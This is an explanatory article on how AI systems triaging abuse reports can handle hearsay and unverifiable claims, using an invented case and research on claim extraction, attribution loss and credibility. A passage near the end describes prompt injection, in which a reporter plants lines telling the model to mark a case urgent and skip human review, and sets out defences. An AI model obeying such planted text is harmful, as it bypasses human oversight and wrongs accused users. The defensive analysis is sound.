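# Evidentiary standards for AI systems that triage abuse reports

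## What abuse-report triage is and why evidence is the hard part

Abuse-report triage means sorting complaints about harassment, threats and other mistreatment by urgency and strength, then deciding whether to act on each one, send it to a human reviewer or take no action. Social networks, game platforms, messaging services, employers, universities and government tip lines do it every day. The reporter is the person who files the complaint, who may or may not be the target of the abuse. The reported person is the one accused. Company staff used to read most reports, with software to flag suspicious posts. Companies now give more and more of the reading to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some also let the models decide the outcome.

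Many abuse reports rest on claims that are hard to verify, such as an account of an unrecorded conversation, a friend's description of an incident, or a screenshot that anyone could have edited. A model can summarise such a report in seconds and still have no way to find out whether the events happened.

### From complaint to appeal

On most platforms a report passes through intake, sorting, a decision and sometimes an appeal. At intake the reporter picks a category from a menu, points to an account or a post, and often adds a short explanation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved part of intake into a chat window, where its AI support assistant can file a report of a scam, an impersonator or other bad content for a user and typically responds in under five seconds (Meta, 2026).

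Sorting is less visible to users. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes how moderators sort reports in Ozone, a tool for the open network on which the social app Bluesky runs. Reports go into queues, each with its own moderators and a running count of pending, escalated and actioned cases. Moderators can filter reports by type, or by whether they concern an account or a single post, and can order them by date. A person or a model still has to read each report to assess how serious it is and how well its claims hold up, because date order reflects neither.

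The decision can be milder than a ban. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) quotes the definition of moderation in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. The definition covers demoting a post, cutting off its advertising income, removing it, and suspending or closing the account. A moderator can also close the report and do nothing. Escalation means passing a case from the automated system to a human reviewer when the system should not decide alone, or from a reviewer to someone more senior. An appeal reopens the decision, usually because the reported person objects to a penalty, though a reporter may also object that the platform did nothing.

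### What language models changed

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text, mainly to predict the next word. Through this training it learns to process and produce language in general, so an operator can give it a new task by describing the task in writing.

Older moderation tools were classifiers, which take in one post and return a score, such as how likely the post is to be hate speech. They learn from thousands of hand-labelled examples and tend to catch open insults but miss sarcasm and coded language, as Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Changing the rules means labelling again. With an LLM, the operator can put the written policy into the model's instructions, along with the post, the conversation around it and the reporter's explanation, and get back a judgment with reasons. Wisniak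 cites OpenAI's estimate that GPT-4 cut the cycle for policy changes from months to hours.

Large models are slow and expensive to run on every post, so platforms generally use small, fast models to screen most posts and keep the large ones for ambiguous cases. Kath and colleagues also describe LLMs at the review stage, where they condense long comment threads or video transcripts for human moderators and draft the explanation that a user receives. Reports suit this arrangement because they are far fewer than posts, they arrive as free text, and somebody has to tell the serious ones from the rest. In April 2025, Wisniak listed identifying serious reports as a possible use, but called the whole field experimental and unproven.

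### How far the practice has spread

Eleven months later, in March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement over the next few years and depend less on outside contractors. The new tools run on LLMs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026); Meta had previously combined older AI detection with human moderators from firms such as Accenture. Meta said it would introduce each system only once that system consistently beat the existing method. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped some 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They work in languages that 98% of people online speak, while the earlier tools covered about 80 languages.

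Meta's shift to automated review went faster than "the next few years" suggests. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by June LLMs had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Meta's models made 13% fewer errors than its human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) reports that engineers trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in past appeals, and that staff complained the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

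Meta announced that people would keep a role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals against disabled accounts. In practice, the division between human and automated decisions seems less clear. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a user whose appeal against a mistaken ban ended in an automated refusal.

Figures for other platforms are plentiful, partly because EU law requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, and the largest ones twice, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). These figures need careful reading. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically and without human review, Social Media Today reported. Its moderation staff for the region fell from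 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. Worldwide, TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 178 million of them through automated detection, and later reinstated 8.8 million, according to IT-Online.

Neither set of numbers measures LLM triage of reports. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* still described language models as a pilot, so older classifiers probably account for much of the automation. Nearly all the removals also happen before any user complains. In South Africa, the only country for which IT-Online gives the share, it was 99.6%. The game platform Roblox uses AI and thousands of human experts to moderate billions of pieces of content a day in 25 languages (Roblox, 2025), but that figure counts content rather than reports, which are far fewer.

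Some companies have kept people in charge of reports. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview* describes using automation for spam networks and coordinated attacks, and a human moderator for every harassment report, on a network that grew from 25 to 41 million users that year. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, did not use automation on the notices of illegal content it received from the EU in the second half of 2025. Practice in 2026 therefore ranges from full human review to a target of handling nine in ten requests without human review, and no company publishes figures that separate the reports it could check from those it could not.

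### Messages on the platform and events out of sight

That missing distinction matters more than the choice of model. When a user reports a TikTok video, TikTok reviews the video itself against its rules, and everyone involved can look at the same video. They may disagree about whether the words break a rule, such as whether a joke amounts to a threat or a slur is a quotation, but nobody disputes that the words are there.

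Meta's published tests all involve evidence that its systems could inspect. Accounts that impersonate celebrities and posts that solicit sex sit on Meta's own servers. So do the signs of a stolen account, which one of its systems recognised by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A fake sporting goods shop was on an outside website, but the system could inspect its logo, prices and web address. Meta's 13% advantage over human reviewers probably reflects such material too, since counting errors requires somebody to know the right answer, and often nobody at the company knows it when an event left no record.

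Other reports concern conduct that the system never had access to, such as a voice call, an in-person meeting, or messages on a different app. The first question is whether the conduct happened at all. The model has only a description, and a fluent description of an invented threat can look exactly like one of a real threat. Interpreting policy better does not help much, because the rule is seldom in doubt (nearly every platform forbids threats).

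Governments have the same problem with tips from the public. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists a deployed system, *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, in which an LLM adds a short summary to tips that people send to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) over the web and helps staff find those in urgent categories. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that the system uses commercial models through technology from the data company Palantir and can also translate tips. The summary saves an analyst time, but it contains no information about the alleged conduct beyond what the tipster wrote.

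### Maya, Dan and Leo

Suppose Maya, Leo and Dan use the same chat platform. Maya files a report against Leo, saying her friend Dan told her that Leo had threatened him in a voice call. Nobody recorded the call, Maya was not on it, and Dan has not filed a report.

Dan could give a first-hand account, meaning a statement by someone who says they saw, heard or received the conduct themselves. Maya's account is second-hand, or hearsay in the everyday sense, because it passes on what someone else said happened. She has first-hand knowledge only of what Dan told her. Her report can therefore be wrong in several ways. She may have misremembered or invented the conversation with Dan. Dan may have exaggerated, misheard or made up the call. Leo's words may sound worse in the retelling, and even an exact transcript might not settle how bad they were. Kath and colleagues cite work showing that "Sorry,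 I cannot do it for you" can come across as neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice.

A claim is unverifiable if no record or witness available to the system can confirm or refute it. Whether Leo's threat is unverifiable depends on what the system can access. If the model works only from Maya's text, the claim is unverifiable. If the platform keeps call logs, it can check whether Dan and Leo spoke that evening, but not what they said. If a moderator can write to Dan, the system has a witness. The label describes what the system can check and implies nothing about Maya's honesty, since many true claims are unverifiable.

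Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that does not depend on the first one. A message in which Leo refers to the threat would corroborate it, and so would an account from another person on the call. A second friend who also heard the story from Dan would make it more believable that Dan tells this story, but would not corroborate the threat, because both friends' accounts of the call come from Dan. Dan's own statement would be better evidence than Maya's version of it, but the two together would still rest on Dan's word alone.

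### Hearsay in the courtroom

Under Rule 801 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which U.S. Courts' *The Hearsay Rule* reproduces, hearsay is a statement that someone made other than as a witness at the present trial or hearing, and that one side offers to prove that its content is true. Rule 802 excludes such statements unless a statute or another rule allows them, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine someone who is not there.

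By that test, a first-hand account can be hearsay. If Dan wrote down exactly what Leo said to him and a lawyer offered the page instead of calling Dan to testify, the page would ordinarily be hearsay. So would practically every abuse report, if someone offered it in court to prove what it alleges. A triage system that used the legal category would treat Dan's report and Maya's alike, hiding the difference a moderator most needs to see. The everyday distinction between first-hand and second-hand accounts is more useful for triage.

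The courtroom definition of hearsay is more precise about the purpose for which a statement is offered. The official notes to Rule 801, in the copy hosted by Justia, exclude from hearsay any statement that matters only because someone made it. Leo's alleged threat fits this description because the harm comes from saying it, so a witness who heard it could repeat it in court without violating the hearsay rule. Dan's remark to Maya is different because it matters only if it is true. If a lawyer offered Maya's written report instead of calling her to testify, the court would face hearsay within hearsay, because her report contains Dan's statement. Rule 805, as summarized by Indiana University, admits such a report only if each statement qualifies for a hearsay exception.

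Platforms are not courts, so these rules don't bind them, and a moderator is free to take Maya's report into account. How much weight it deserves is a separate question from the standard of proof, which is how sure the moderator must be before acting. American civil courts mostly use the preponderance of the evidence, which a claim meets when it is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the civil standard, a platform could penalise Leo only if it concluded that he probably threatened Dan. It could write to Dan to ask what happened without reaching that conclusion.

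## Turning a report into a list of claims, sources and checks

A triage model has to read Maya's report as several claims with different sources to work out that Dan is the person to write to. Suppose Maya wrote, "Dan told me Leo threatened him in a voice call last night. He's scared to log back in." This contains at least four claims: Leo and Dan spoke last night, Leo threatened Dan, Dan told Maya about the threat, and Dan is now afraid. The second claim matters most.

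An evidence record is a structured summary of a report that lists each claim, its source and what the platform checked. A model can draft most of it from the report, and ordinary software can fill in the rest.

### Separating the claims and their sources

Fact-checking software has long needed to split sentences, because a sentence with two assertions may be half true. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) requires that each claim make a single checkable assertion, that the claims together cover the original, that every name, date and number survive, and that no claim repeat another. The software it describes also repairs a model's mistakes. If a model splits a sentence about Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize and starts the second claim with "He", the software replaces it with his name. Maya's second sentence needs the same repair, since "He" could be Dan or Leo.

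These requirements don't keep hearsay marked as hearsay. A model could turn Maya's first sentence into "Leo threatened Dan in a voice call last night", which would probably pass the automatic checks because it is a single assertion and keeps both men's names. But it omits that Maya heard this from Dan. A splitter for abuse reports also needs a rule that every secondhand claim must include who passed it on.

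Exact quotation helps with this. The method in *Attributable by Construction* (2026) ties each claim to specific words at a specific place in a source document. In its drug recall example, the manufacturer blames an outside supplier for an impurity, while investigators trace the contamination to the manufacturer's own plant. The extracted claims include both accounts and mark the contradiction, but an ordinary model summary of the same articles includes only the manufacturer's account. A triage record will need to keep conflicting accounts in the same way once Leo gives his version. Quotation also preserves the abusive words, which Kath and colleagues report that LLMs often clean up or leave out when they explain why a post is harmful.

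A reviewer should be able to see which of a model's additions are guesses. Claimify, the extraction tool in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), uses square brackets to mark text that the model inferred from context. In that notation, the last claim in Maya's report would read "[Dan] is scared to log back in", which shows the reviewer that the model inferred the name.

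Next, the model records who observed each event and how the account reached the platform. The phrase "Dan told me" does not settle this, because Dan may have witnessed the event or may be passing on what someone else said, a distinction Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) draw in *LaunderBench*, a test of how models handle sources. If Dan heard about the threat from another friend, Maya's account is a step further from the event than it looks. Jiao and colleagues had twelve models read chains in which up to six people passed on a report, and label how each person knew. Four models labelled every link correctly and another made one mistake. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, called 41 of 60 relayed reports first-hand, even when the whole chain was spelled out. An operator therefore has to test the model it plans to use on this task.

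### The record for Maya's report

The model then marks which claims the platform's logs could confirm or refute. Software should run the lookup and copy the answer into the record, because a model asked what a log contains may make something up. In this invented case, the platform keeps call and login times but records no audio.

| Claim | Who could know first-hand | Route to the platform | Available check | Result |
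|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo and Dan had a voice call last night | Leo, Dan | Dan to Maya to platform | Call log | Confirmed: one call, 17 minutes |
| Leo threatened Dan during the call | Leo, Dan, anyone else on the call | Dan to Maya to platform | No recording; a moderator could ask Dan | Unknown; Maya does not give Leo's words |
| Dan told Maya about the threat | Dan, Maya | Maya to platform | Message log, if they talked on the platform; a moderator could ask Dan | Unknown; Maya does not mention where they talked |
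| Dan is afraid to log back in | Dan | Maya to platform; she may be quoting Dan or guessing | Login times | No login since the call; reason unknown |

The call log is consistent with Maya's story but doesn't show that Leo threatened anyone. If the log had shown no call, that would have counted against the story, though Leo and Dan might have talked on another app. Dan's absence since the call could be due to fear or to a busy day at work. The record should end with the open questions, nearly all of which Dan can answer: what Leo said, whether anyone else was listening, whether Leo has contacted Dan since, and whether Dan wants the platform to do anything.

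If a model instead returns only "threat of violence, high confidence", a moderator cannot tell whether the confidence comes from a log or from the force of Maya's writing. If Dan later explains that Leo was joking, the moderator can update one row of the record, but could not tell from a verdict alone what the explanation changes. Leo can also dispute a particular claim if he appeals. The record leaves open how much hearsay should count, so the platform can decide that with an open rule that applies to everyone.

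### What summaries drop

Many existing tools, such as the ICE tip system, pass on a prose summary instead of a list of claims. If the summary turns "Dan told me Leo threatened him" into "Leo threatened Dan", it leaves out that the reporter heard this from Dan. The weight of the accusation depends on that fact, and the moderator has no reason to suspect it is missing.

The closest measurement of how often summaries drop attribution comes from news. For *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), Park, Yang and Vaniushkina had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic summarise 2,000 articles and judge each other's summaries for several kinds of distortion. On average, the judges flagged 44.9% of summaries for stating as plain fact a claim that the article attributes to someone, for example by dropping "Police said". The judges differed so much in strictness (a standard deviation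 of 24.5 points) that the true rate could be well above or below this. The same judges found that only 1.4% of summaries dropped who was responsible for a harmful act. This combination is about the worst for someone accused on hearsay, because a summary can present the accusation as fact while still identifying them as responsible.

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) use the term "attribution drift" for cases where an AI tool presents a source's opinion as fact. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources, questions about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained errors, few of which were invented names or numbers. A more typical error turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, but they did not count these cases separately. NotebookLM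 made errors in 13% of its answers and the other two in 40%, which suggests that required citations help, though the sample is small and the tools differ in other ways.

Turning a report into a list of claims can also remove its hedges. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 model summaries with the original scientific texts and found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B stated conclusions too broadly in 26–73% of cases, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. Those models are now old, and research papers differ a lot from complaints, so the figures are a reason to test a triage model, not an estimate of its error rate.

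A second model can check each summary for lost attribution, but it can also reject sound summaries. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes adding three checks to a model that grades summaries, one of them for reported speech presented as real events. The share of sound summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%.

Jiao and colleagues tested a more direct fix, attaching a model's own label for a source to the summary it writes. They wrote 100 scenarios in which several web pages repeat a claim that goes back to one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. GPT-4o recognised the weakness in 97 scenarios when asked about the sourcing. It then wrote a summary and answered a question from the summary alone, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Only 3 did when the label was attached.

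The label worked equally well in a data field or in a fixed English sentence. Asking for a more careful summary also stopped weak claims from passing as fact, but models reading those summaries accepted only 344 of 384 well-supported claims, compared with all 384 when they had a correct label. So the benefit comes from passing on a source judgment that later steps cannot reword.

The same property is a danger when the judgment is wrong. Jiao and colleagues deliberately used a poor model to label some sources, and the models that relied on the wrong labels presented the claim as fact in 159 of 164 cases. The experiment also used one claim at a time, while Maya's short report has four. Someone still has to audit the record, although it is easier to audit than a summary.

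### Software that helps people write reports

A claim can also change before the platform receives it. Meta's assistant files reports through a chat, and anyone can ask a chatbot to write a complaint. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae showing that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints and that the language of these complaints is measurably different.

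Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives people a reason to want help reporting illegal content, because they must explain their reasons with enough substance, give the web address, identify themselves and state that they are acting in good faith. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 450 people in Germany on a copy of a social media site. Each person saw twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and had to choose the legal provision, explain the choice and pick an action. A third worked without AI, a third had an assistant that suggested one provision with a short rationale, and a third had an assistant that set out arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with an assistant got correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on the other.

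When the advice was wrong, 74% of those who saw arguments on several provisions still chose correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion. When the advice was right, those who saw a single suggestion did about as well (86.7% against 82.0%, a difference that could be chance) and were faster (a median of 204 seconds against 236). Wrong advice did the most damage when it was nearly right. Platforms sort reports partly by category, so an intake assistant that confidently suggests a plausible but wrong category can send a report to the wrong queue.

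Sekwenz and colleagues also had two trained coders rate the written explanations on coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, reasoning and overall quality. They found no reliable difference between any of the groups. They write in the abstract that the single suggestion "can degrade" explanations, but their results don't show this. The assistants changed which provision people chose but left the quality of their arguments roughly the same. This is only mildly reassuring about whether AI help makes weak claims look strong, because neither assistant drafted the explanation. Everyone in the experiment also had the offending post on the screen, and Maya has nothing comparable.

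*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether wording affects how AI systems decide complaints. Models rewrote complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 36 styles, as if the writers differed in age, education, class and where they lived, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each complainant deserved money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions on money 2.6–6.3% of the time. Changing relevant facts, such as adding a documented bank error, moved the decisions 49 to 387 times more than changing the style did.

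Polishing the wording alone therefore seems a fairly small risk, but inventing details seems a large one. The rewriting models were told to preserve the facts, yet two other models that audited the rewrites found material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. An assistant that turns "Leo threatened him" into "Leo threatened to come to his house" has changed the allegation. A platform can limit the damage by keeping the reporter's own words beside any polished version and by asking separately, "Did you see or hear this yourself?"

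### The conversation around a message

If the alleged abuse happened in messages on the platform, the record can include the messages around the reported one. These can help show what the reported message meant, because friends insult each other as a joke in private chats, and a polite sentence can carry a threat that only its recipient understands. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) studied 80,053 Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. People labelled a sample of the messages after reading the ten that came before each one. An LLM then judged 7,525 of them, with the preceding 50 messages as context, and a second pass reviewed the messages the first had flagged.

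Human labelers marked only 40 of those messages as harassment. The LLM found 24 of them and raised 109 false alarms. A standard toxicity classifier found 13 with 135 false alarms, and a combination of 30 classifiers found 16 with 82. The LLM's second pass cut its false alarms from 156 to 109, but it also seems to have thrown out indirect hostility, such as a message about having loathed someone for years.

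Lu and colleagues' results don't show how much of the improvement came from the conversation, because the LLM differed from the older classifiers in other ways too, and they report no run of it without the earlier messages. Context doesn't help every model, since the toxicity classifier did worse with whole conversations than with single messages. Lu and colleagues also tuned the LLM's instructions on the same labelled messages they used for scoring, which probably inflated its score. Even so, only 18% of the messages it flagged were harassment. That share should be higher for reported messages, because harassment is surely more common among them than among all of a teenager's messages.

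For Maya's report, the useful messages would be any that Leo sent Dan after the call. A message like "I meant what I said" looks harmless on its own, but alongside a logged call and an alleged threat it should get a row in the record, with the lines around it. Reading private messages intrudes on people's privacy, which is a good reason to look only at the conversation between the people the report names. On services with end-to-end encryption, the platform may not be able to read the messages unless Dan sends them.

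### Reports made in bad faith

Some people file false reports, and some organise others to do the same. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes reports that people use to attack a private individual from "poison reports", which are meant to wreck a platform's ability to tell true reports from false ones. Swatting is an extreme example of the first kind, in which a caller invents a serious crime so that armed police confront the victim. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, celebrities' fans have publicly coordinated mass reports to take down criticism, according to a case study by Zhao and Chen cited in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023).

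Case studies show that such campaigns happen, but they can't show what share of all reports are false. A platform's own count would have a similar flaw because it would include only the false reports that the platform caught.

Coordinated false reports are easier to spot than a single false one. Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment* recommends combining several detection signals against coordinated harassment, and the same approach suits coordinated reporting. Useful signals include dozens of reports within minutes, shared phrasing, new accounts, and reporters who never had contact with the reported person. The source column of the evidence record also helps, because forty reports that all trace back to one post asking people to complain count as one source. None of these signals proves bad faith. A public outburst can also bring forty honest complaints in ten minutes, so a burst of reports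 is better grounds for human review than for dismissal. EU law also requires platforms to stop processing notices for a time from people who frequently file baseless ones.

Anyone with basic editing software can fabricate a screenshot, and close inspection may not expose it. For messages on the platform, the reliable check is the platform's own copy, so moderators should ask for a link or an in-app report wherever possible. For a screenshot from another service, they can check whether the dates, account names and layout make sense, but a careful forger will get those right. The record should list such an image as supplied by the reporter, which means it does not corroborate the reporter's account.

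LLMs have a newer weakness, which security researchers call prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the report as text, so a reporter can add lines meant for the model, such as an order to mark the case urgent and skip human review. The reported person can do the same in a profile or in messages that the model will read as evidence. Filters for suspicious phrases catch the crude attempts.

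A sturdier defence is to let the model that reads the raw text do nothing but fill in the record, with a fixed set of allowed values for most fields. Software checks that each quotation appears in the original and runs the log lookups, and a separate step chooses the action from the record without seeing the report. Text that seems to address a machine goes to a person. An attacker can still target the reading step. In the experiment by Jiao and colleagues, 159 of 164 answers were wrong, which suggests that a false entry made at that step would pass through uncorrected, though they did not test deliberate attacks on the labelling. The log results are the hardest part of the record to corrupt this way, because no wording in the report can change when Leo and Dan spoke.

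## How much weight second-hand and unverifiable accounts deserve

The record for Maya's report traces the threat claim from Dan to Maya to the platform. A moderator still has to decide how much to discount the claim because it is second-hand. Courts have argued about this for centuries, and many of their reasons apply to a platform even though their rules do not.

### Why courts distrust hearsay

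When Dan says that Leo threatened him, he could be wrong in four ways. He may have misheard Leo over a bad connection, misremembered the words since, be lying, or say "threatened" where most people would say "insulted". Lawyers call these problems of perception, memory, sincerity and wording. Someone who can question Dan can probe all four by asking how clear the line was, what exactly Leo said and whether the two had fallen out. Questioning Maya, who heard the account from Dan, is much less useful. She can describe how upset he sounded, but she doesn't know whether the line was clear, and she may add her own errors of memory and wording to his.

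John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise shaped the modern American law of evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". SAVE's *32 Judicial Decisions Have Upheld Cross-Examination in Title IX Cases* (2021) quotes the line in defence of questioning at campus hearings. Wigmore's claim is more a belief than a measured finding, since hard questioning can also rattle an honest witness. Still, it explains why a court would rather exclude a statement than hear one that nobody can test.

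The same courts allow more than two dozen exceptions, most for situations that remove one or two of the four doubts. A court can admit what someone said during an event, or in the shock just after it, because the speaker had little time to forget or invent. It can admit what patients tell doctors to get treatment, because patients have a strong reason to be accurate. It can admit routine business records, because staff make them regularly and the business depends on them. If the speaker cannot testify, it can also admit some statements that damage the speaker, because people seldom make up things that hurt themselves.

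A triage team can learn more from these exceptions than from the ban. Suppose Dan sent Maya a message at 9:14 that read "he says he's coming to my house", and the call log shows that he was on the phone with Leo at 9:14. Maya's memory and wording no longer matter, because the message contains Dan's own words. Dan's memory hardly matters either, because he wrote the message during the call. He could still have misheard or lied, but a moderator now has two doubts to consider instead of eight.

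### Excluding hearsay or weighing it

On the traditional account, American trials exclude hearsay partly because jurors might trust it too much. A fixed rule can settle whether to exclude a statement, since the answer is yes or no, but it can't measure how much weight the statement deserves. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) wrote the courtroom definition of hearsay as a software rule. A language model picks the facts out of a description, and the software applies the rule to them. Across three fields and eleven models, this method did better than showing the model a few worked examples.

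American government agencies mostly admit hearsay and weigh it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales, a truck driver in San Antonio, claimed disability benefits after he hurt his back lifting something at work. His own doctor testified in person that he was disabled, but the hearing examiner turned him down, relying on written reports by doctors who did not appear and on a medical adviser who had never examined him. Social Security law already allowed these hearings to admit evidence that a court would refuse. The Court had to decide whether the reports could be "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, when live witnesses contradicted them.

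In Richardson v. Perales, the Supreme Court held six to three that doctors' written reports could support denying a disability claim, even though the reports were hearsay. Each doctor had examined Perales personally, used standard tests and had no stake in the result. Five specialists had independently reached consistent findings. Perales could have subpoenaed the doctors for questioning but had not. The majority also mentioned cost, since the agency held over 20,000 disability hearings a year, but said that this did not decide the case. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that questioning the doctors was essential and that hearsay alone should never defeat a claim.

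*Perales* gives less support to reports like Maya's than its reputation suggests. The doctors' reports were first-hand written accounts, hearsay only in the courtroom sense, and closer to a statement from Dan than to Maya's version of it. A 1938 ruling had held that "mere uncorroborated hearsay or rumor" is not substantial evidence. The majority did not overturn that ruling, but read it as applying to material with no rational value as proof. Nobody accused Perales's doctors of lying, and the majority treated a 1970 welfare case as different because people's truthfulness was at issue there, as it nearly always is in abuse reports.

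Campus hearings show what happens when a rule instead excludes untested statements. Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education, obliges colleges that take federal money to deal with sexual harassment. In 2020 the Department of Education required colleges to hold live hearings with cross-examination and barred decision-makers from relying on any statement by a party or witness who did not submit to it. If a student had described an assault to three friends that night but could not face the hearing, decision-makers could not have relied on the friends' accounts of what the student said.

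The bar also protected guilty students, who could keep a confession or apology out of the case just by refusing to answer questions, as the National Women's Law Center (NWLC) points out. In July 2021 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, struck down the bar while upholding most of the rest of the rule. According to a summary by the State University of New York (SUNY, 2021), he found that the Department had not adequately explained why it would give the accused a reason to skip the hearing. The U.S. Department of Education's *Letter to Students, Educators, and other Stakeholders* (2021) told colleges that the ruling applied nationwide. Panels could now consider emails, texts, police reports and medical records even if the people quoted in them never came to the hearing.

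After a court vacated the 2020 Title IX rule's bar on untested statements, the Biden administration replaced the whole rule in August 2024, and a federal court then threw out the replacement. *Ed. Dept. Officially Kills Biden Rule That Added LGBTQ+ Protections* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the 2020 regulations have effectively applied since early 2025. The Department announced on 28 September 2026 that it was formally rescinding the 2024 rule (Knott, 2026, *Trump Administration Formally Rescinds Biden Title IX Rule*). The bar on untested statements probably did not return, because going back to a regulation does not by itself revive a sentence that a court has vacated. The Department could try to adopt it again with better reasons, so a college should check the current wording before it writes its procedures. *What the Education Department’s return to 2020 Title IX rules means* (Altavena, 2026)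 describes a lawsuit against Cornell University and others that has renewed scrutiny of campus investigations.

A platform that ignored statements from everyone it could not question would repeat the mistake, because Leo could keep his own incriminating messages out of the case by not replying to the moderator. Weighing every statement, tested or not, removes that incentive, but it leaves the moderator with the harder job of deciding how much weight each one deserves.

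### What workplace investigators look for

Human resources staff face the same problem when two employees give opposite accounts of a conversation that nobody else heard. In 1999, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, issued guidance listing five factors for judging credibility: plausibility, motive to lie, corroboration, past record and demeanour.

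The EEOC replaced that 1999 guidance in 2024 with its *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace*, and on 22 January 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind the replacement (EEOC, 2026). The announcement does not mention the 1999 guidance, so the five factors currently have no clear official source. Investigators still use them. The law firm Weiss Serota Helfman Cole + Bierman traces them to the law of evidence, jury instructions and decades of practice, none of which depends on the EEOC. The vote also did not change the law against harassment.

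A system that sees only text and platform data can assess some of these factors much better than others.

| Factor | Question for the investigator | What a text-only system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could this have happened as described? | Check the story for contradictions and against logs; it cannot tell a dull lie from a dull truth |
| Motive to lie | Would anyone gain from a false account? | Find quarrels and earlier reports on the platform; it cannot see a dispute over rent or a breakup |
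| Corroboration | Does a separate source support it? | Search logs and messages, and trace who heard what from whom |
| Past record | Has the reported person done this before? | Look up confirmed violations on this platform only |
| Demeanour | How does the person look and sound? | Nothing |

A text-only system loses little by being unable to observe demeanour. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies in which people tried to tell lies from truths, and found an average accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *How to Assess Credibility in Workplace Investigations*, Maurer (2026) interviews Shana Bridgeman, an investigator and a partner at Weiss Serota, who warns employers about relying on instinct or demeanour and advises them to start with corroboration in every case. Checking for corroboration is also what a text-only system does best,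 but it would still need some protection against being swayed by how frightened or articulate Maya's message sounds.

A user's past record also needs careful interpretation. A confirmed threat last year makes a new threat by the same user more likely, but six unconfirmed reports might mean either that the user threatens people or that one group of users dislikes them. If the platform lets each unconfirmed report make the next one more believable, that group's grudge can eventually get the user banned.

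### Putting a number on a relayed account

An investigator can go through all five factors and still not know how far apart in weight Dan's and Maya's accounts should be. They can estimate the gap with Bayes' rule. The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or one true claim for every nine false ones. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

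The starting odds come from the base rate, the share of reports of a given kind that are true. Suppose the base rate for threats in unrecorded calls is 10%, an invented figure, and that Dan gets such things right 90% of the time. The probability that he reports a threat is then 0.9 if Leo threatened him and 0.1 if Leo did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives even odds, a probability of 50%.

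If Dan is right nine times in ten and one case in ten involves a real threat, only half of the threats he reports are real. In 100 cases, he reports 9 of the 10 real threats and wrongly reports a threat in 9 of the other 90, so 9 of his 18 reports are true.

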